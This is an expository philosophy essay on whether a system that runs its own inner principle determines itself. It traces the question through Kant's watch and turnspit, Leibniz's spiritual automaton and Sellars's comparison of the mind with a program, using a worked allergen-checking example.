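# Relative spontaneity: does a system that runs its own program determine itself?

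## What the question is and what it assumes

In philosophy, spontaneity means activity that comes from the system itself, not impulsiveness. Someone who works patiently through a long division acts spontaneously in this sense, while someone swept through a doorway by a crowd does not. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) made the idea central to his account of the mind, arguing that human beings receive impressions through the senses but produce thoughts from themselves. In a 1970 lecture, which O'Shea (2017) reconstructs in *Thought, Freedom, and Embodiment in Kant and Sellars*, the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars raised a doubt about how much this spontaneity amounts to. Perhaps a mind produces its thoughts only as a computer produces its results, by applying set routines to whatever data reach it.

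Relative spontaneity is activity that comes from an inner principle that depends on outside causes, either to set it going or to make it what it is. An inner principle is whatever inside a system determines how it passes from one state to the next, such as a spring, a set of dispositions or a program. Absolute spontaneity would be activity from an inner principle that nothing outside the system determines.

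A puppet, a watch and a computer show why it is hard to say which systems determine themselves. The puppet's arm moves only when a puppeteer pulls a string. Once the watch's owner has wound it, its spring drives the hands for a day or so. The computer takes in data, and its program then carries it through a long series of states, some of which the programmer may never have foreseen. Most people would say that the puppet does not determine itself. For the watch and the computer, the answer depends on what "by itself" means, and the phrase has at least four meanings.

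### Four meanings of "by itself"

The weakest meaning is that the system needs no outside cause for each step. The watch meets this condition, unlike the puppet. A computer meets it while it processes data it already holds. A program that waited for a key press before every operation would be much closer to the puppet.

Someone who says a system determines itself may also mean that nothing outside it started its activity. A watch doesn't meet this standard, because its owner wound it, and neither does a computer that starts when a user enters a command. People often don't meet it either, because much of what anyone thinks in a day begins with something they saw or heard.

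A more demanding meaning concerns where the inner principle comes from. A watchmaker chose the spring and a programmer wrote the program, so even a machine that needed no winding or command would run on something that came from outside it. Ellis (2017), in *The Case for Absolute Spontaneity in Kant's Critique of Pure Reason*, contrasts a given inner principle with a self-acquired one. It is not obvious what acquiring one's own principle would involve. If a program rewrites part of itself, the new part comes from the system, but the part that did the rewriting came from the programmer. Human beings also owe much of their character to parents and teachers.

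Finally, "by itself" can mean that the system acts for reasons that it takes as its own. The system's causal history does not obviously settle how it relates to its reasons. Merritt (2009), in *Reflection, Enlightenment, and the Significance of Spontaneity in Kant*, discusses Kant's example of a student who has mastered the system of the German philosopher Christian Wolff. The student can draw conclusions from Wolff's definitions without help, but if someone disputes one of the definitions, he has no idea where to find another. Kant calls him a plaster cast of a living human being. On Merritt's account, thinking for oneself is a matter of degree, which she illustrates with four geometry students. The first can recite all of Euclid but can't solve any problem that is not already in the book, and Merritt doubts that this student is thinking at all. The second solves new problems when a teacher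 sets them, the third finds problems worth solving, and the fourth might have principled grounds for rejecting Euclid.

Either meaning can apply without the other. If a woman hears an argument from a friend, tests it and accepts it, her reason is her own even though it came from outside. The student of Wolff needs no prompting from one inference to the next, but the reasons he relies on are still Wolff's.

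### Kant's vocabulary

Kant divides the powers of the mind into receptivity and spontaneity. Receptivity is the capacity to be affected. When someone picks up a stone, the pressure they feel in the hand is a sensation, which Kant defines in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) as the effect of an object on the mind so far as the object affects us. Spontaneity is the mind's power to produce representations from itself. A representation is roughly a mental state through which the mind is aware of something. The thought that the stone is too heavy for the shelf is a representation that requires spontaneity, because the feeling of pressure does not contain it.

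The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant* describes spontaneity as a power that needs no external trigger. This is a strong reading, since a mind might form its own thoughts but only when the senses supply an occasion. For Ellis, the question is whether a capacity that receives its object from elsewhere can still bring about its own exercises.

Kant mainly has in mind the faculty of understanding, the capacity to form concepts and judge with them. The senses let us see a brown shape move across the park, and the understanding lets us think of it as a dog.

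Synthesis is the activity of combining representations into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* explains it with a house too large to see all at once. A visitor walks round it, sees one side after another, and takes them all to be sides of one house. Anyone who denied this would be mistaken. If the visitor grew up there, they may also connect the house with a feeling of nostalgia, but a stranger who felt nothing would not be mistaken. Kant calls this second kind of connection association. It forms through repetition, without any activity on the thinker's part, as when a child who gets chicken soup only when ill comes to connect soup with illness.

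A judgment joins concepts into a claim that is true or false. "The stone is heavy" is a judgment about the stone, while "When I carry the stone, I feel a pressure" describes only what the carrier feels. On many readings, judging also involves a commitment. Ellis holds that a person who judges must be ready to answer "why?", and that this readiness separates a judgment from a knee-jerk belief.

Apperception is a thinker's consciousness of its thoughts as its own. A dog with a thorn in its paw feels pain and pulls the paw away, but in Kant's view it cannot think "I am in pain", because that would require it to represent itself as the subject of the state. Kant holds that the "I think" must be able to accompany all my representations, though it need not actually do so and usually does not. This claim also concerns the unity of a thought, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates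 with an example from the psychologist William James. If a twelve-word sentence is divided among twelve men and each thinks hard about his one word, there is no consciousness of the whole sentence anywhere among them.

The last distinction, between appearances and things in themselves, is the most contested. The house that the visitor sees is an appearance, meaning an object as human beings experience it in space and time. Kant held that space and time belong to the human way of perceiving. The thing in itself is what exists independently of that way of perceiving, and he held that nobody can have knowledge of it. Some scholars think he meant two classes of objects, others that he meant two aspects of the same objects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no standard interpretation. The distinction matters here because Kant's defence of human freedom depends on it.

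### Causes, determinism and compatibilism

An efficient cause is whatever brings about an event, such as a push that makes a door swing. Wet pavement is a ground for judging that it has rained, whereas the light that travels from the pavement to someone's eye is part of the efficient cause of their judging so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) roughly defines causal determinism as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. Compatibilists hold that free will is compatible with determinism, and incompatibilists deny it.

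One incompatibilist argument bears directly on the phrase "by itself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004, revised 2024) introduces it by noting that a person is the source of picking up a cup of coffee in a way that she is not the source of her heartbeat. On this argument, she acts freely only if she controls the action, and she controls it only if she is its ultimate source. To be the ultimate source, she must contribute some condition that the action needs and for which nothing independent of her was already sufficient. But if determinism is true, the remote past and the laws of nature were already sufficient, before she was born, for everything she does. Nobody would then be the ultimate source of anything, so nobody would act freely.

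Most compatibilists reject the demand for an ultimate source, but they have seldom disputed that determinism rules one out. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes thought a man was free if he found "no stop" in doing what he had the will to do. This is too simple, because a person acting on a hallucination may do exactly what she wants, unobstructed, and still not seem free. Later compatibilists have added conditions to deal with such cases, including some about how people relate to their own wants.

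Kant rejects any answer of this type in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He argues that even if a being owed its existence and whole character to nothing outside itself, not even to God, each of its actions would still follow from its earlier states, and the past is no longer in its power when it acts. Morality, he argues, requires transcendental freedom, the power to begin a series of events without an earlier cause determining one to do so. He finds no room for this power among appearances, where everything happens in time, so he attributes it to the person as a thing in itself. He therefore says that we might in principle calculate a man's future conduct as reliably as an eclipse and still maintain that the man is free.

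Ellis argues that in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, transcendental freedom, a power to begin chains of events, is distinct from the spontaneity of the understanding, a power to produce acts of thought. Both are ways of bringing something about from oneself. If they are distinct, someone could grant that thinking is absolutely spontaneous and leave open whether the will is free.

### Randomness, consciousness and automation

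Escaping determinism would not be enough to make a system determine itself. If a lottery machine draws its numbers from radioactive decay, perhaps nothing in the past fixes the next number, but the machine does not determine it either. Kant says that exempting a being in time from the law of causality would hand it over to "blind chance". Self-determination requires that something belonging to the system in the right way determine the outcome, and the dispute is over what counts as the right way.

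Consciousness is also distinct from self-determination. A patient can watch and feel her knee jerk under the doctor's hammer, but her awareness does not make the movement her own action. Kant applies this point to a whole life by imagining a human being as a marionette, or as one of the French inventor Jacques de Vaucanson's mechanical figures, that God has built and wound up. Self-consciousness would make such a figure a "thinking automaton", but it would be deluded if it mistook its awareness of its own activity for freedom. These definitions leave open whether a system that feels nothing could determine itself. The answer depends partly on whether apperception requires feeling.

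Engineers call a system autonomous when it operates without human intervention. A robot vacuum cleaner that finds its way round a flat is autonomous in this sense, which comes close to needing no outside cause for each step. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law on which it acts, but the vacuum cleaner follows rules that its manufacturer wrote. A soldier who is under orders all day has very little autonomy in the engineer's sense. He may still have Kant's if he refuses to sign a false report because he holds himself bound not to lie.

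### What depends on the answer

Responsibility is the older of the two concerns. Nobody blames a puppet, and people complain about a slow watch to its maker or repairer. Kant thought that a thief's action is morally wrong only if it was in his power, at the time, not to steal, though punishing him might be useful even if he could not have refrained. As O'Shea recalls, Kant also distinguished persons from things by whether we can impute actions to them. If a system has only relative spontaneity, some earlier cause always contributes to what it does. Incompatibilists conclude that the system is never properly responsible. Compatibilists think it can be, provided that it has the right inner organisation, which a watch plainly lacks.

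The other concern is whether we can rely on a system's stated reasons. Ellis distinguishes two senses in which a thought is "mine": I am its source, and I am answerable for it. A listener who accepts someone's reasons usually relies on both. Suppose a manager rejects an applicant because of their surname but cites a lack of experience. The surname is the operative reason, meaning the one the manager acted on. Lack of experience might be a good reason to reject someone, but it doesn't explain this rejection. The same can happen in a computer if one routine makes a decision and a separate routine writes the justification.

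The difficulty remains even when the answer is sincere. When Kant's student cites one of Wolff's definitions, he cites the real basis of his conclusion. But he would have cited a different definition just as confidently if his teachers had taught him that one, so his answer is poor evidence that the definition is right.

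## Kant's watch and turnspit

Kant distinguished relative from absolute spontaneity in his lectures on metaphysics, using household machines as examples. One was the turnspit, a device for roasting meat. In the weight-driven kind, a cook winds up a weight on a cord, and as the weight sinks it turns the spit through a set of gears. About ten years later, Kant returned to the turnspit in the *Critique of Practical Reason* to argue against Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz (1646–1716), whose followers dominated German philosophy when Kant was a student. Leibniz thought that a mind produces all its states from itself. Kant answered that a mind with only this kind of freedom would be no freer than a turnspit.

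### The lecture passage

In the passage, which Ellis quotes at length, Kant defines absolute spontaneity as self-activity from an inner principle "according to the power of free choice". Something that acts spontaneously under a condition has spontaneity only "in some respect". Kant's first example is a body that someone has shot off, such as a cannonball. His next examples, a watch and a turnspit, have what he calls automatic spontaneity because they move themselves according to an inner principle, the spring in the watch and the weight in the turnspit. But the craftsman who built the machine determined that inner principle from outside, so the machine's spontaneity is not "without qualification".

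These words come from student notes on Kant's lectures, and Kant never published them himself. Kant in the Classroom's *Metaphysics Notes*, an online guide to the surviving manuscripts, traces the history of the notes in detail. The manuscript was a neat copy, not the notes a student took in the lecture hall. It had ruled lines under its headings and gaps where the copyist apparently could not read a word. The editor Karl Pölitz printed parts of it in 1821, and the pages he sent to the printer then disappeared. The lectures probably date from about 1777 to 1780. One clue is that the notes refer in the past tense to the philosopher Christian August Crusius, who died in October 1775. Another is that they treat water as an element, which Kant would have known was wrong by 1785 at the latest.

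A second copy agreed almost word for word with Pölitz's text in the part on psychology, which includes this passage. But *Kant in the Classroom* explains that both copies go back to the same lost set of notes. Their agreement is evidence that the copyists were careful, but not that the first student heard Kant correctly. Kant also taught from Alexander Baumgarten's textbook, the *Metaphysica*, and quoted it throughout his career, so some of the wording may be Baumgarten's. The examples are more reliably Kant's than the wording, because a projectile, a clock and a turnspit all reappear in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, which Kant published.

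### The definition

The account of the machines amounts to a definition with two clauses. A system is relatively spontaneous if

1. each change in it follows from the state it is in together with its inner principle, and
2. something outside the system fixed that principle.

If $s$ is the system's present state and $P$ is its inner principle, the next state is always $P(s)$. Nothing outside the system appears in this formula. Outside causes are needed only to explain why the system has this $P$ and not another.

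A system is absolutely spontaneous if it satisfies the clause about steps but not the clause about origin. Its principle could lack an outside origin because the system somehow gave itself the principle, which is how Ellis understands absolute spontaneity in thinking, or because nothing fixed the principle. Judged only by the two clauses, a watch that had no maker and had been ticking for all eternity would be absolutely spontaneous. But few people would call it free, and Kant's phrase about free choice presumably rules it out.

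The ordinary watch fits the definition of relative spontaneity well. How its hands move depends on how far the spring has unwound and on how the watchmaker built the spring and gears. The owner who winds it changes the state of the spring but not the principle. It makes no difference that the watchmaker had a plan. If lightning had fused scrap into a working watch, outside causes would still have fixed its principle.

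The turnspit is a less clear case, because its weight sinks only under the pull of the earth. A watch would keep running in empty space, but a turnspit would stop. If the earth counts as outside the system, an outside cause acts on the turnspit at every moment, and the turnspit does not satisfy the clause about steps. Kant seems to view it as a cook would, as something nobody needs to push once it is wound up. Whether a system moves itself therefore depends partly on where one draws its boundary.

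The cannonball is the worst fit among Kant's examples, because he names a spring and a weight as inner principles but names none for the ball. It keeps moving because every body tends to keep its velocity. The gunner gave the ball its velocity, which is part of its state, but not that tendency. (Gravity and the air also act on the ball in flight, though Kant ignores them.) So the ball depends on an outside cause to set it moving, whereas the watch also depends on one to be the kind of thing it is. Kant's phrase "under a condition" is loose enough to cover both kinds of dependence, and relative spontaneity in the wide sense includes both.

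### Leibniz's spiritual automaton

A finger can stop a watch, and a strong wind can push a cannonball off course, but Leibniz believed that nothing else in creation could affect a monad. Monads, in his view, are the simple substances, without parts, that ultimately make up the world, and every soul is one of them. He wrote that they have no windows through which anything could come in or go out. Each monad contains a law that produces its perceptions in sequence, so that every perception arises from the ones before it.

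Leibniz held that soul and body never affect each other, even though a table seems to cause a woman's pain when she stubs her toe on it. He explained such cases by pre-established harmony. God created souls and bodies so that the soul's perceptions and the body's movements match at every moment. The woman's pain grows out of earlier perceptions in her soul, most of them too faint for her to notice, and it arrives just as her toe meets the table. When she decides to sit down, her body is already moving to the chair according to mechanical laws.

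Leibniz illustrated this with a mechanical servant. Suppose someone knows every order a master will give tomorrow and builds a machine to carry out each one at the right moment. The master can still order whatever he likes, and the machine will seem to obey him, but his words have no effect on its gears.

Leibniz held this view partly for physical reasons. René Descartes had thought that the soul could not add motion to the body but could change the direction of its motion, as a rider steers a horse. Leibniz objected that colliding bodies preserve their total direction as well as their total force, so a soul that steered its body would break the laws of nature. He also rejected the theory that God moves the body whenever the soul wishes it, because this would require constant miracles.

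Leibniz called the soul a spiritual automaton. An automaton, in the older sense, is a thing that moves itself, and the soul is a spiritual one because it runs on perceptions and has no mechanical parts. The French philosopher Pierre Bayle objected that nobody can be the true cause of something he does not know how to make. A man who has never learned to sew can't sew two stitches, and nobody knows how ideas come about. Leibniz replied that a drop of oil becomes round on water without knowing any geometry. People need to know how to sew because they do it on purpose, but most ideas form in the soul by its nature, without any decision. Leibniz's notion of spontaneity therefore includes much that a person never chose to think or feel.

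Bayle also argued that feeling free doesn't prove that we are free. He imagined a weathervane that always gets a desire to turn in some direction at the same moment the wind pushes it that way. Knowing nothing about wind, it would be sure that it turned by itself. Leibniz thought this was a good argument against the usual theories but not against his own, because on his theory no other created thing can turn the soul as the wind turns the weathervane.

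Leibniz's soul therefore satisfies the clause about steps far better than any watch. Its origin is harder to judge. Leibniz said that the soul depends on God and on itself. God creates the soul complete with its law, much as Kant's craftsman makes a watch, but on Leibniz's account God did not design anyone's nature. Before creating anything, God surveyed all the possible worlds, including their inhabitants and everything they would ever do, and chose the best. Creating that world brought its people into existence without changing what they were. A watchmaker decides how strong the spring will be, whereas Leibniz's God is closer to a customer choosing from an endless shelf of watches that nobody made. This removes the outside designer without giving the soul any say in its own nature.

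### What Leibniz adds to get freedom

Leibniz thought that a free being must have intelligence as well as spontaneity, and that its actions must be contingent. In his view, every simple substance has spontaneity, including the souls of animals, which he thought could not reason.

He defined intelligence as distinct knowledge of what one is choosing. When a man hits someone in a rage, the blow comes from him and is spontaneous, but he is less free the less clearly he sees what he is doing. Freedom in this sense comes in degrees, and people can increase it indirectly. The man can't stop being angry at will, but while he is calm he can plan to leave the room next time, and in the long run he can form better habits.

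For Leibniz, an action is contingent if its opposite involves no contradiction. He contrasted such actions with the fact that space has three dimensions, which he thought geometry alone made necessary. If a man takes the left-hand road, there is another possible world in which he takes the right-hand one, so his reasons "incline without necessitating". But his choice was never open in the ordinary sense, because Leibniz also held that everything in a human being is certain and determined beforehand and that a person always follows the strongest inclination.

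Leibniz rejected the idea that freedom means choosing between perfectly balanced options. In one puzzle, an ass stands between two equally attractive meadows and can't decide which to enter. Leibniz agreed that it would starve, but he thought the situation impossible, since nobody could divide the ass and the whole universe around it into two exactly matching halves. Some difference, perhaps too small to notice, would always incline the ass toward one meadow.

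As a young man Kant had accepted most of this, so when he attacked the spiritual automaton in 1788, he was also attacking his own earlier view. *Henry E. Allison, Kant's Conception of Freedom* (Choi and McLear 2022), a review of Allison's book, quotes Kant's 1755 definition of spontaneity as action that comes from an inner principle. On that definition, spontaneity counts as freedom when the thought of what is best determines it.

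### The argument from the past

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant considers a man who has committed a theft. He asks how the man could have left it undone, as morality required, if earlier causes made it necessary. Some philosophers answer that an action is free as long as the cause that determines it lies inside the agent. In this sense, a clock moves its hands freely, and a projectile flies freely once it has left the gun. Kant calls this "comparative" freedom and dismisses the answer as a "wretched subterfuge".

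1. Every event in time follows necessarily from what came before it.
2. A person's action is an event in time.
3. So the action follows necessarily from what came before it.
4. What came before is past, and the past is no longer in the person's power when she acts.
5. So what makes the action necessary is not in her power when she acts.
6. If what makes an action necessary is not in a person's power, she does not act freely.

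It follows that nobody whose actions are events in time ever acts freely, unless there is some other way of regarding the same actions.

Kant's argument still applies if someone objects that the past was in a person's power when it was present. People blame a drunk driver who can't brake in time at midnight because he could have stopped drinking at nine. But Kant can apply the same argument to nine o'clock, because the drinking followed necessarily from how things were at eight, and by nine nobody could change that. If the series of earlier states goes back forever, he says, the person only continues it and never begins it. If it had a first member, as it would for a soul that God created, the soul did not choose that first state either.

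No step of the argument involves anything outside the person, so it applies even to Leibniz's soul, which has as much independence as a created thing could have, since no other creature contributes to any of its states. What the soul does on Tuesday still follows from its state on Monday, and by Tuesday it can no longer do anything about Monday. A system therefore needs more than independence to determine itself. This is harder to see with a watch, because its failure to determine itself could be blamed on the watchmaker or the owner who winds it.

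Kant therefore sets different tests in his lectures and his book. The watch fails the test in the lecture because something outside it fixed its principle. A being that owed its existence to nothing else would pass that test, at least by its two clauses, but still fail the one in the book. In the lecture Kant treats absolute spontaneity and transcendental freedom as the same thing. His later argument gives a reason to distinguish them, since a principle could be free of all outside influence and still work entirely through earlier states.

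Kant also denies that a system determines itself just because its inner causes are mental. He distinguishes an *automaton materiale*, which matter moves, from Leibniz's *automaton spirituale*, which ideas move, a phrase Sellars later used in his comparison with the computer. Kant thinks it doesn't matter for responsibility whether the inner causes are instincts or thoughts formed by reason. If the will had only Leibniz's kind of freedom, it would be as free as a turnspit, which also moves by itself once someone has wound it up, because in both cases each state follows necessarily from an earlier one. Leibniz thought Bayle's weathervane was deceived because the wind turned it, but on Kant's argument it would be just as deceived if it had its own motor.

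A follower of Leibniz would object to the word "necessarily", because there are possible worlds in which the thief walks past the shop. I don't think this objection gets very far, 

because Kant needs only the claim that, given the actual past, the theft was certain to happen, and Leibniz accepts that. A possible world in which the thief walks on gives him no way of walking on in this one.

### Kant's way out

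Kant did not conclude that nothing can determine a free action. Choi and McLear distinguish determinism, on which every act has some ground that necessitates it, from predeterminism, on which an earlier event and the laws of nature necessitate it. They argue that Kant rejected only predeterminism about free acts. Suppose a witness tells the truth because lying would be wrong. The wrongness of lying is not an earlier event. If reason itself determines her to tell the truth, her action is determined, but not by her past.

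To allow for this, Kant considers the thief as a thing in itself, which is not in time, so nothing comes before the thief's choice. Everything he does over his life then expresses a single character that he has given himself. Kant admits that this solution is hard to state clearly, but asks whether any other is easier.

Kant supports this by pointing to conscience. A man may explain a past wrong by bad habits he gradually fell into, and still reproach himself for it. The English chemist and philosopher Joseph Priestley, who believed that all human actions were necessary, thought such remorse was absurd, and Kant praised him for his consistency. Remorse shows that people regard themselves as having been free. But the conscious weathervane would also regard itself as free, so the feeling is weak evidence that they were. Kant puts more weight on the moral law, reasoning that if the thief ought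 not to have stolen, he must have been able not to steal. Someone who doubts that people have this ability can also doubt that the obligation requires it.

It's still not obvious why a person's own past should count against her freedom. Choi and McLear suggest that Kant's new theory of time explains this. Once Kant came to see time as belonging to the senses, anything that happened in time depended, in his view, partly on something foreign to the intellect. An act of the intellect in time would then not come purely from the intellect, even if nothing outside the person had interfered. This would explain why Kant could accept Leibniz's view in 1755, when he still thought time was real independently of the mind, but not later. The argument in the *Critique of Practical Reason* uses a simpler premise, that nobody can now do anything about the past.

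God raises the same problem as the craftsman in Kant's lectures. If God created the person as a thing in itself, the ultimate source of the person's actions seems to lie in what Kant calls "a foreign hand". Kant replies that creation is not an event in time. God creates things in themselves, while actions in the world of the senses are appearances, so God causes the agent to exist without causing the actions. This removes God from the chain of earlier causes, and so deals with the argument from the past. It is a weaker answer to the clause about origin. If God made the person, including whatever in the person produces the actions, then something outside the person fixed the inner principle, whether or not this happened in time. Kant says that being a creature makes no difference, but by his own definition in the lectures it seems to, and philosophers still argue about agents that someone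 else has designed.

### The Leibnizian answer

A Leibnizian can reply that Kant is asking for the wrong thing, because self-determination means being determined by one's own nature. Suppose a woman finds a wallet and returns it because she is honest. By Kant's argument she is unfree, because she can't now change the years that made her honest. But her honesty is part of what she is like, not an outside force, and returning the wallet would not be more her own doing if her honesty had nothing to do with it. If nothing about her settled what she did, it would be an accident, like the swerve that the ancient philosopher Epicurus attributed to atoms in order to escape fate. Leibniz thought that people would be worse off if they could will things for no reason.

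Leibniz also had a different idea of what is in a person's power. Even necessary actions would be in our power, he wrote, as long as we perform or omit them when hope or fear moves our will. The woman can't change her past, but she would have kept the wallet if she had wanted to. On this understanding of power, her fixed past doesn't imply that she wasn't free. Leibniz added that punishment can work on beings whose actions are necessary, since people train dogs and horses with it. He was less sure that such beings could deserve punishment for its own sake, and desert is what concerns Kant.

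Kant could ask whether she was able to want anything else. Leibniz replies that people will to act and do not, strictly speaking, will to will. If they had to, they would also need to will to will to will, and so on without end. The same difficulty arises for Kant's timeless self. If it adopted its character for a reason, something about it made that reason count, and if it had no reason, the choice looks like chance. Kant's best answer is that the nature of reason determines the choice. But then he agrees with Leibniz that a free being is one whose own nature determines what it does, and Choi and McLear argue that he held some version of this view throughout his career. The remaining dispute is whether that nature can work through a series of states in time and still leave the person free.

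The turnspit is a problem for the Leibnizian as well. Its nature also determines its motions, so self-determination must require something more. Leibniz would say it requires intelligence. The woman returns the wallet because she understands that it belongs to someone else, whereas nothing in the turnspit represents the meat, the fire or any reason to keep turning.

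## Sellars's comparison of the mind with a programmed computer

It is easy to deny that a turnspit determines itself, because a turnspit does not think. Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) considered a thinking machine, one that applies concepts and draws conclusions by running a program. He discussed it in his 1970 presidential address to the Eastern Division of the American Philosophical Association, *this I or He or It (The thing) which thinks*. He took the title from a phrase in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, and he asked how much of what Kant says there about the mind would also be true of such a machine.

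Sellars wanted to keep Kant's account of thinking and still regard people as wholly natural beings. Sachs argues in *A Cybernetic Theory of Persons* that Sellars did so by drawing on behaviourist psychology and cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. (A thermostat turns the heating on, and the resulting warmth makes it turn the heating off.) Sellars also modelled thinking on speech. According to O'Shea, he explained what a thought is by the role it plays. For example, the sight of smoke leads someone to think "there's a fire", and that thought leads them to fetch water. This describes what leads to the thought and what follows from it, but not what the thinker is made of.

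### What "I think" leaves open

The phrase in Sellars's title comes from the Paralogisms, a chapter about attempts to prove from "I think" alone that the soul is a simple, lasting and immaterial substance. One of these proofs argues that I am a substance, something that exists in its own right, because I am always the subject of my thoughts and can't think of myself as a property of something else. Maraguat (2007), in *Apercepción y sistemas causales*, explains that for Kant the proof uses "thinking being" in two senses. One premise is about a kind of object we might meet in experience, while the other is only about whatever does the thinking. All that follows is that the subject of a thought must regard itself as the subject of that thought, which leaves open what kind of thing it is. Similarly, we know that the winner of a race finished first, but we can't tell from this alone whether the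 winner was a person or a horse.

According to another proof, I am aware of being the same "I" at different times, so a single thing must have lasted throughout. Kant replies that a series of different things could have the same awareness if each passed its thoughts on to the next. Similarly, if every new captain of a ship wrote "I" in the log and carried on from the last entry, a reader might well believe that one man wrote it all. Sellars compared this possibility to the materialist view that a person's thoughts are states of a system that keeps losing old particles and gaining new ones.

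Sellars credited Kant with three claims about the "I". First, it is a being of unknown kind that thinks. Second, thinking is something it does, so it doesn't merely have thoughts as a drawer has letters in it, but knowing that it thinks doesn't tell us what sort of being it is. Third, it must have some nature. We can't know what that nature is, but we can know that it is not material substance.

Sellars did not accept that the "I" is immaterial. He argued that if a thing can be made of parts without representing itself that way, then the "I" may simply be the human body, which thinks and also has weight. O'Shea stresses that Sellars offered this as a revision of Kant's view and knew that Kant would have rejected it. Kant thought that no description of matter spread out in space could account for the unity of a thought. Sellars's argument shows only that the "I" could be material. An immaterial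 soul remains just as possible, because "I think" does not specify what kind of thing is thinking.

### Awareness of one's own activity

Kant distinguishes two ways of being aware of oneself. Inner sense is awareness of one's states as they come and go, such as a headache or a tune stuck in one's head. Pure apperception, which "I think" expresses, is awareness of doing something. A man adding up a restaurant bill, for example, is aware of working out the total rather than of having it arrive in his mind as a headache might.

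In a passage that Maraguat cites, Kant comes close to concluding that a human being can't be a machine. He says that a human being knows himself partly through inner actions that he can't attribute to sense impressions. Kant infers that the human being is in part an "intelligible" object, meaning one beyond the reach of the senses.

Sellars thought that awareness of activity leaves more open than that. The man with the bill is aware that he is adding, but this doesn't tell him what set him adding or why he adds in the way he does. The argument can be put in four steps:

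1. When I think, I am aware of my thinking as something I do.
2. This awareness does not tell me what kind of thing does the thinking.
3. A mechanism that works on data according to its own program also does something and does not merely undergo it.
4. So, for all that this awareness tells me, I may be a mechanism of that kind.

Kant had raised a similar possibility near the end of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, where he asks whether reason, even when it lays down laws, might be under the influence of something else. What we call freedom would then be nature again, at the level of higher and more remote causes. He sets the question aside because people who are deciding what to do only need to know what reason prescribes. Maraguat regards this passage as one of the inspirations for Sellars's reading.

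Most of the disagreement is about the third step. The American philosopher Robert Pippin rejected it in 1987, and Maraguat defends Sellars against him. Following a program is the easiest way to see what sort of "doing" it is capable of.

### A small program, step by step

Suppose a restaurant uses a program to check orders for allergens. Its memory holds three facts:

- Satay contains chicken.
- Satay contains peanuts.
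- Anna is allergic to peanuts.

The program has a single rule. If a guest $g$ orders a dish $d$, the dish contains an ingredient $i$, and the guest is allergic to $i$, then the dish is unsafe for that guest:

$$\text{orders}(g,d) \wedge \text{contains}(d,i) \wedge \text{allergic}(g,i) \rightarrow \text{unsafe}(g,d)$$

One evening Anna orders the satay.

| Step | What happens | What came from outside | What did not |
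|---|---|---|---|
| Data arrive | A waiter types in "Anna, satay" | The order, which also sets the program going | The program's readiness to respond to an order |
| The rule fires | The order meets the rule's first condition, so the program looks for an ingredient that meets the other two | The rule, which a programmer wrote | The application of the rule to this order |
| Memory search, first try | The program finds chicken, looks for an allergy to chicken under Anna's name and finds none | The list of ingredients, which the cook entered | The move from chicken to Anna's allergies |
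| Memory search, second try | The program goes back to the list, finds peanuts and then finds Anna's allergy | The entry about Anna, which a receptionist made when she booked | The return to the list after a failed try |
| A conclusion | The screen shows "unsafe for Anna" | Nothing new | The conclusion, which nobody typed in |

After the waiter presses the last key, nobody does anything to the program until the warning appears. Nobody switches it from chicken to peanuts. The cook may never have heard of Anna, and the receptionist may not know what is in satay, so perhaps nobody in the building had put the two facts together.

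But everything in the last column has an explanation that leads back to something outside the system. The program goes back to the list because the programmer wrote it to do so whenever a search fails. It tries chicken before peanuts because the cook happened to enter them in that order. Maraguat likewise notes that Sellars's computer consults its memory only because incoming data have set it going, and that it finds information there only because someone or something outside put it there.

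A watch in state $s$ passes to $P(s)$, where $P$ is its inner principle. In the restaurant, $P$ is the program, and its first step also takes the order, $x$, as input. If $s_0$ is the state of the machine before the order, including its memory, the first new state is $P(s_0, x)$. After that, each state depends only on the one before it, as in the watch, until the warning appears. The only outside input during this calculation is $x$, although outside causes also helped shape $P$ and $s_0$ long before Anna sat down.

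Sellars described the mind's activity in the same terms. Data reach it through the senses, and its "computational dispositions" lead it to carry out logical searches in response. He called this passivity, "though not sheer passivity". Soft wax is sheerly passive, since it just takes the shape of the seal pressed into it. The program had to work on the order to produce the warning about Anna, so the warning doesn't resemble the order as the wax resembles the seal.

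Sellars also called such activity, in Kant's phrase, a cause "the causality of which is caused". The causality of a cause is its actually producing an effect. A stone breaks a window only because a boy threw it, so something else caused the stone to produce its effect. Likewise, the search in the program's memory produces the warning, and the order produces the search.

Suppose Anna's friend Ben, sitting next to her, hears her ask for satay. He remembers that it usually has peanuts in it and that she is allergic to them, and says "You can't eat that". Someone could draw up the same table for him. He overheard the order, he learned about satay from a cookbook, and Anna once told him about her allergy. He is aware of putting these things together himself. If Sellars is right, Ben's awareness is accurate, because he did put them together, but he can't tell from it whether he did so in a fundamentally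 different way from the program.

The comparison is weaker evidence about what Ben is, because a program could reach the same conclusion from the same facts by a different kind of process. Sellars needs only the more modest point that Ben can't tell, by reflecting on what it is like to think, that his own process is different.

### Being determined and being compelled

According to O'Shea, Sellars thought that Kant, like many philosophers, mistakenly assumed that if nature is deterministic, something else must put us into every state we are in. On this view, a natural object can change other things only because other things have first changed it. A row of dominoes behaves this way, since each one stands still until its neighbour knocks it over.

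Sellars replied that the past is "not something with respect to which we are passive". To be passive is to be acted on by something else, which Kant calls a foreign cause. But much of a person's past is not something other than that person.

Suppose a woman is halfway through a long division at noon. If determinism is true, her state at noon, including what she knows about division and the figures she has already written, determines the next digit she writes, say a 4. A minute later someone bumps her elbow and her pen makes something like a 7. Earlier events determined both digits, but only the bump compelled her, because it produced a digit that had nothing to do with the sum. She wrote the 4 because of where she had got to in the sum.

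The same distinction applies to the restaurant's program. When it moves from chicken to peanuts, its previous state and its rule determine what it does. An engineer who deletes the entry about Anna's allergy during the search causes the program to report no danger. A log of the machine's states would show an unbroken series of causes in either case, so telling the two apart requires looking at where the causes lie.

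O'Shea connects Sellars's claim with a distinction between causally relevant circumstances and what he calls pseudo-circumstances. When people say that circumstances forced someone to stay at home, they mean something like a locked door or a broken leg. A determinist may add that the whole state of the universe last week, together with the laws of nature, made it certain that she would stay at home. But that state includes her, with her plans and her dislike of parties, so it isn't a situation she found herself in, as being behind a locked door would be.

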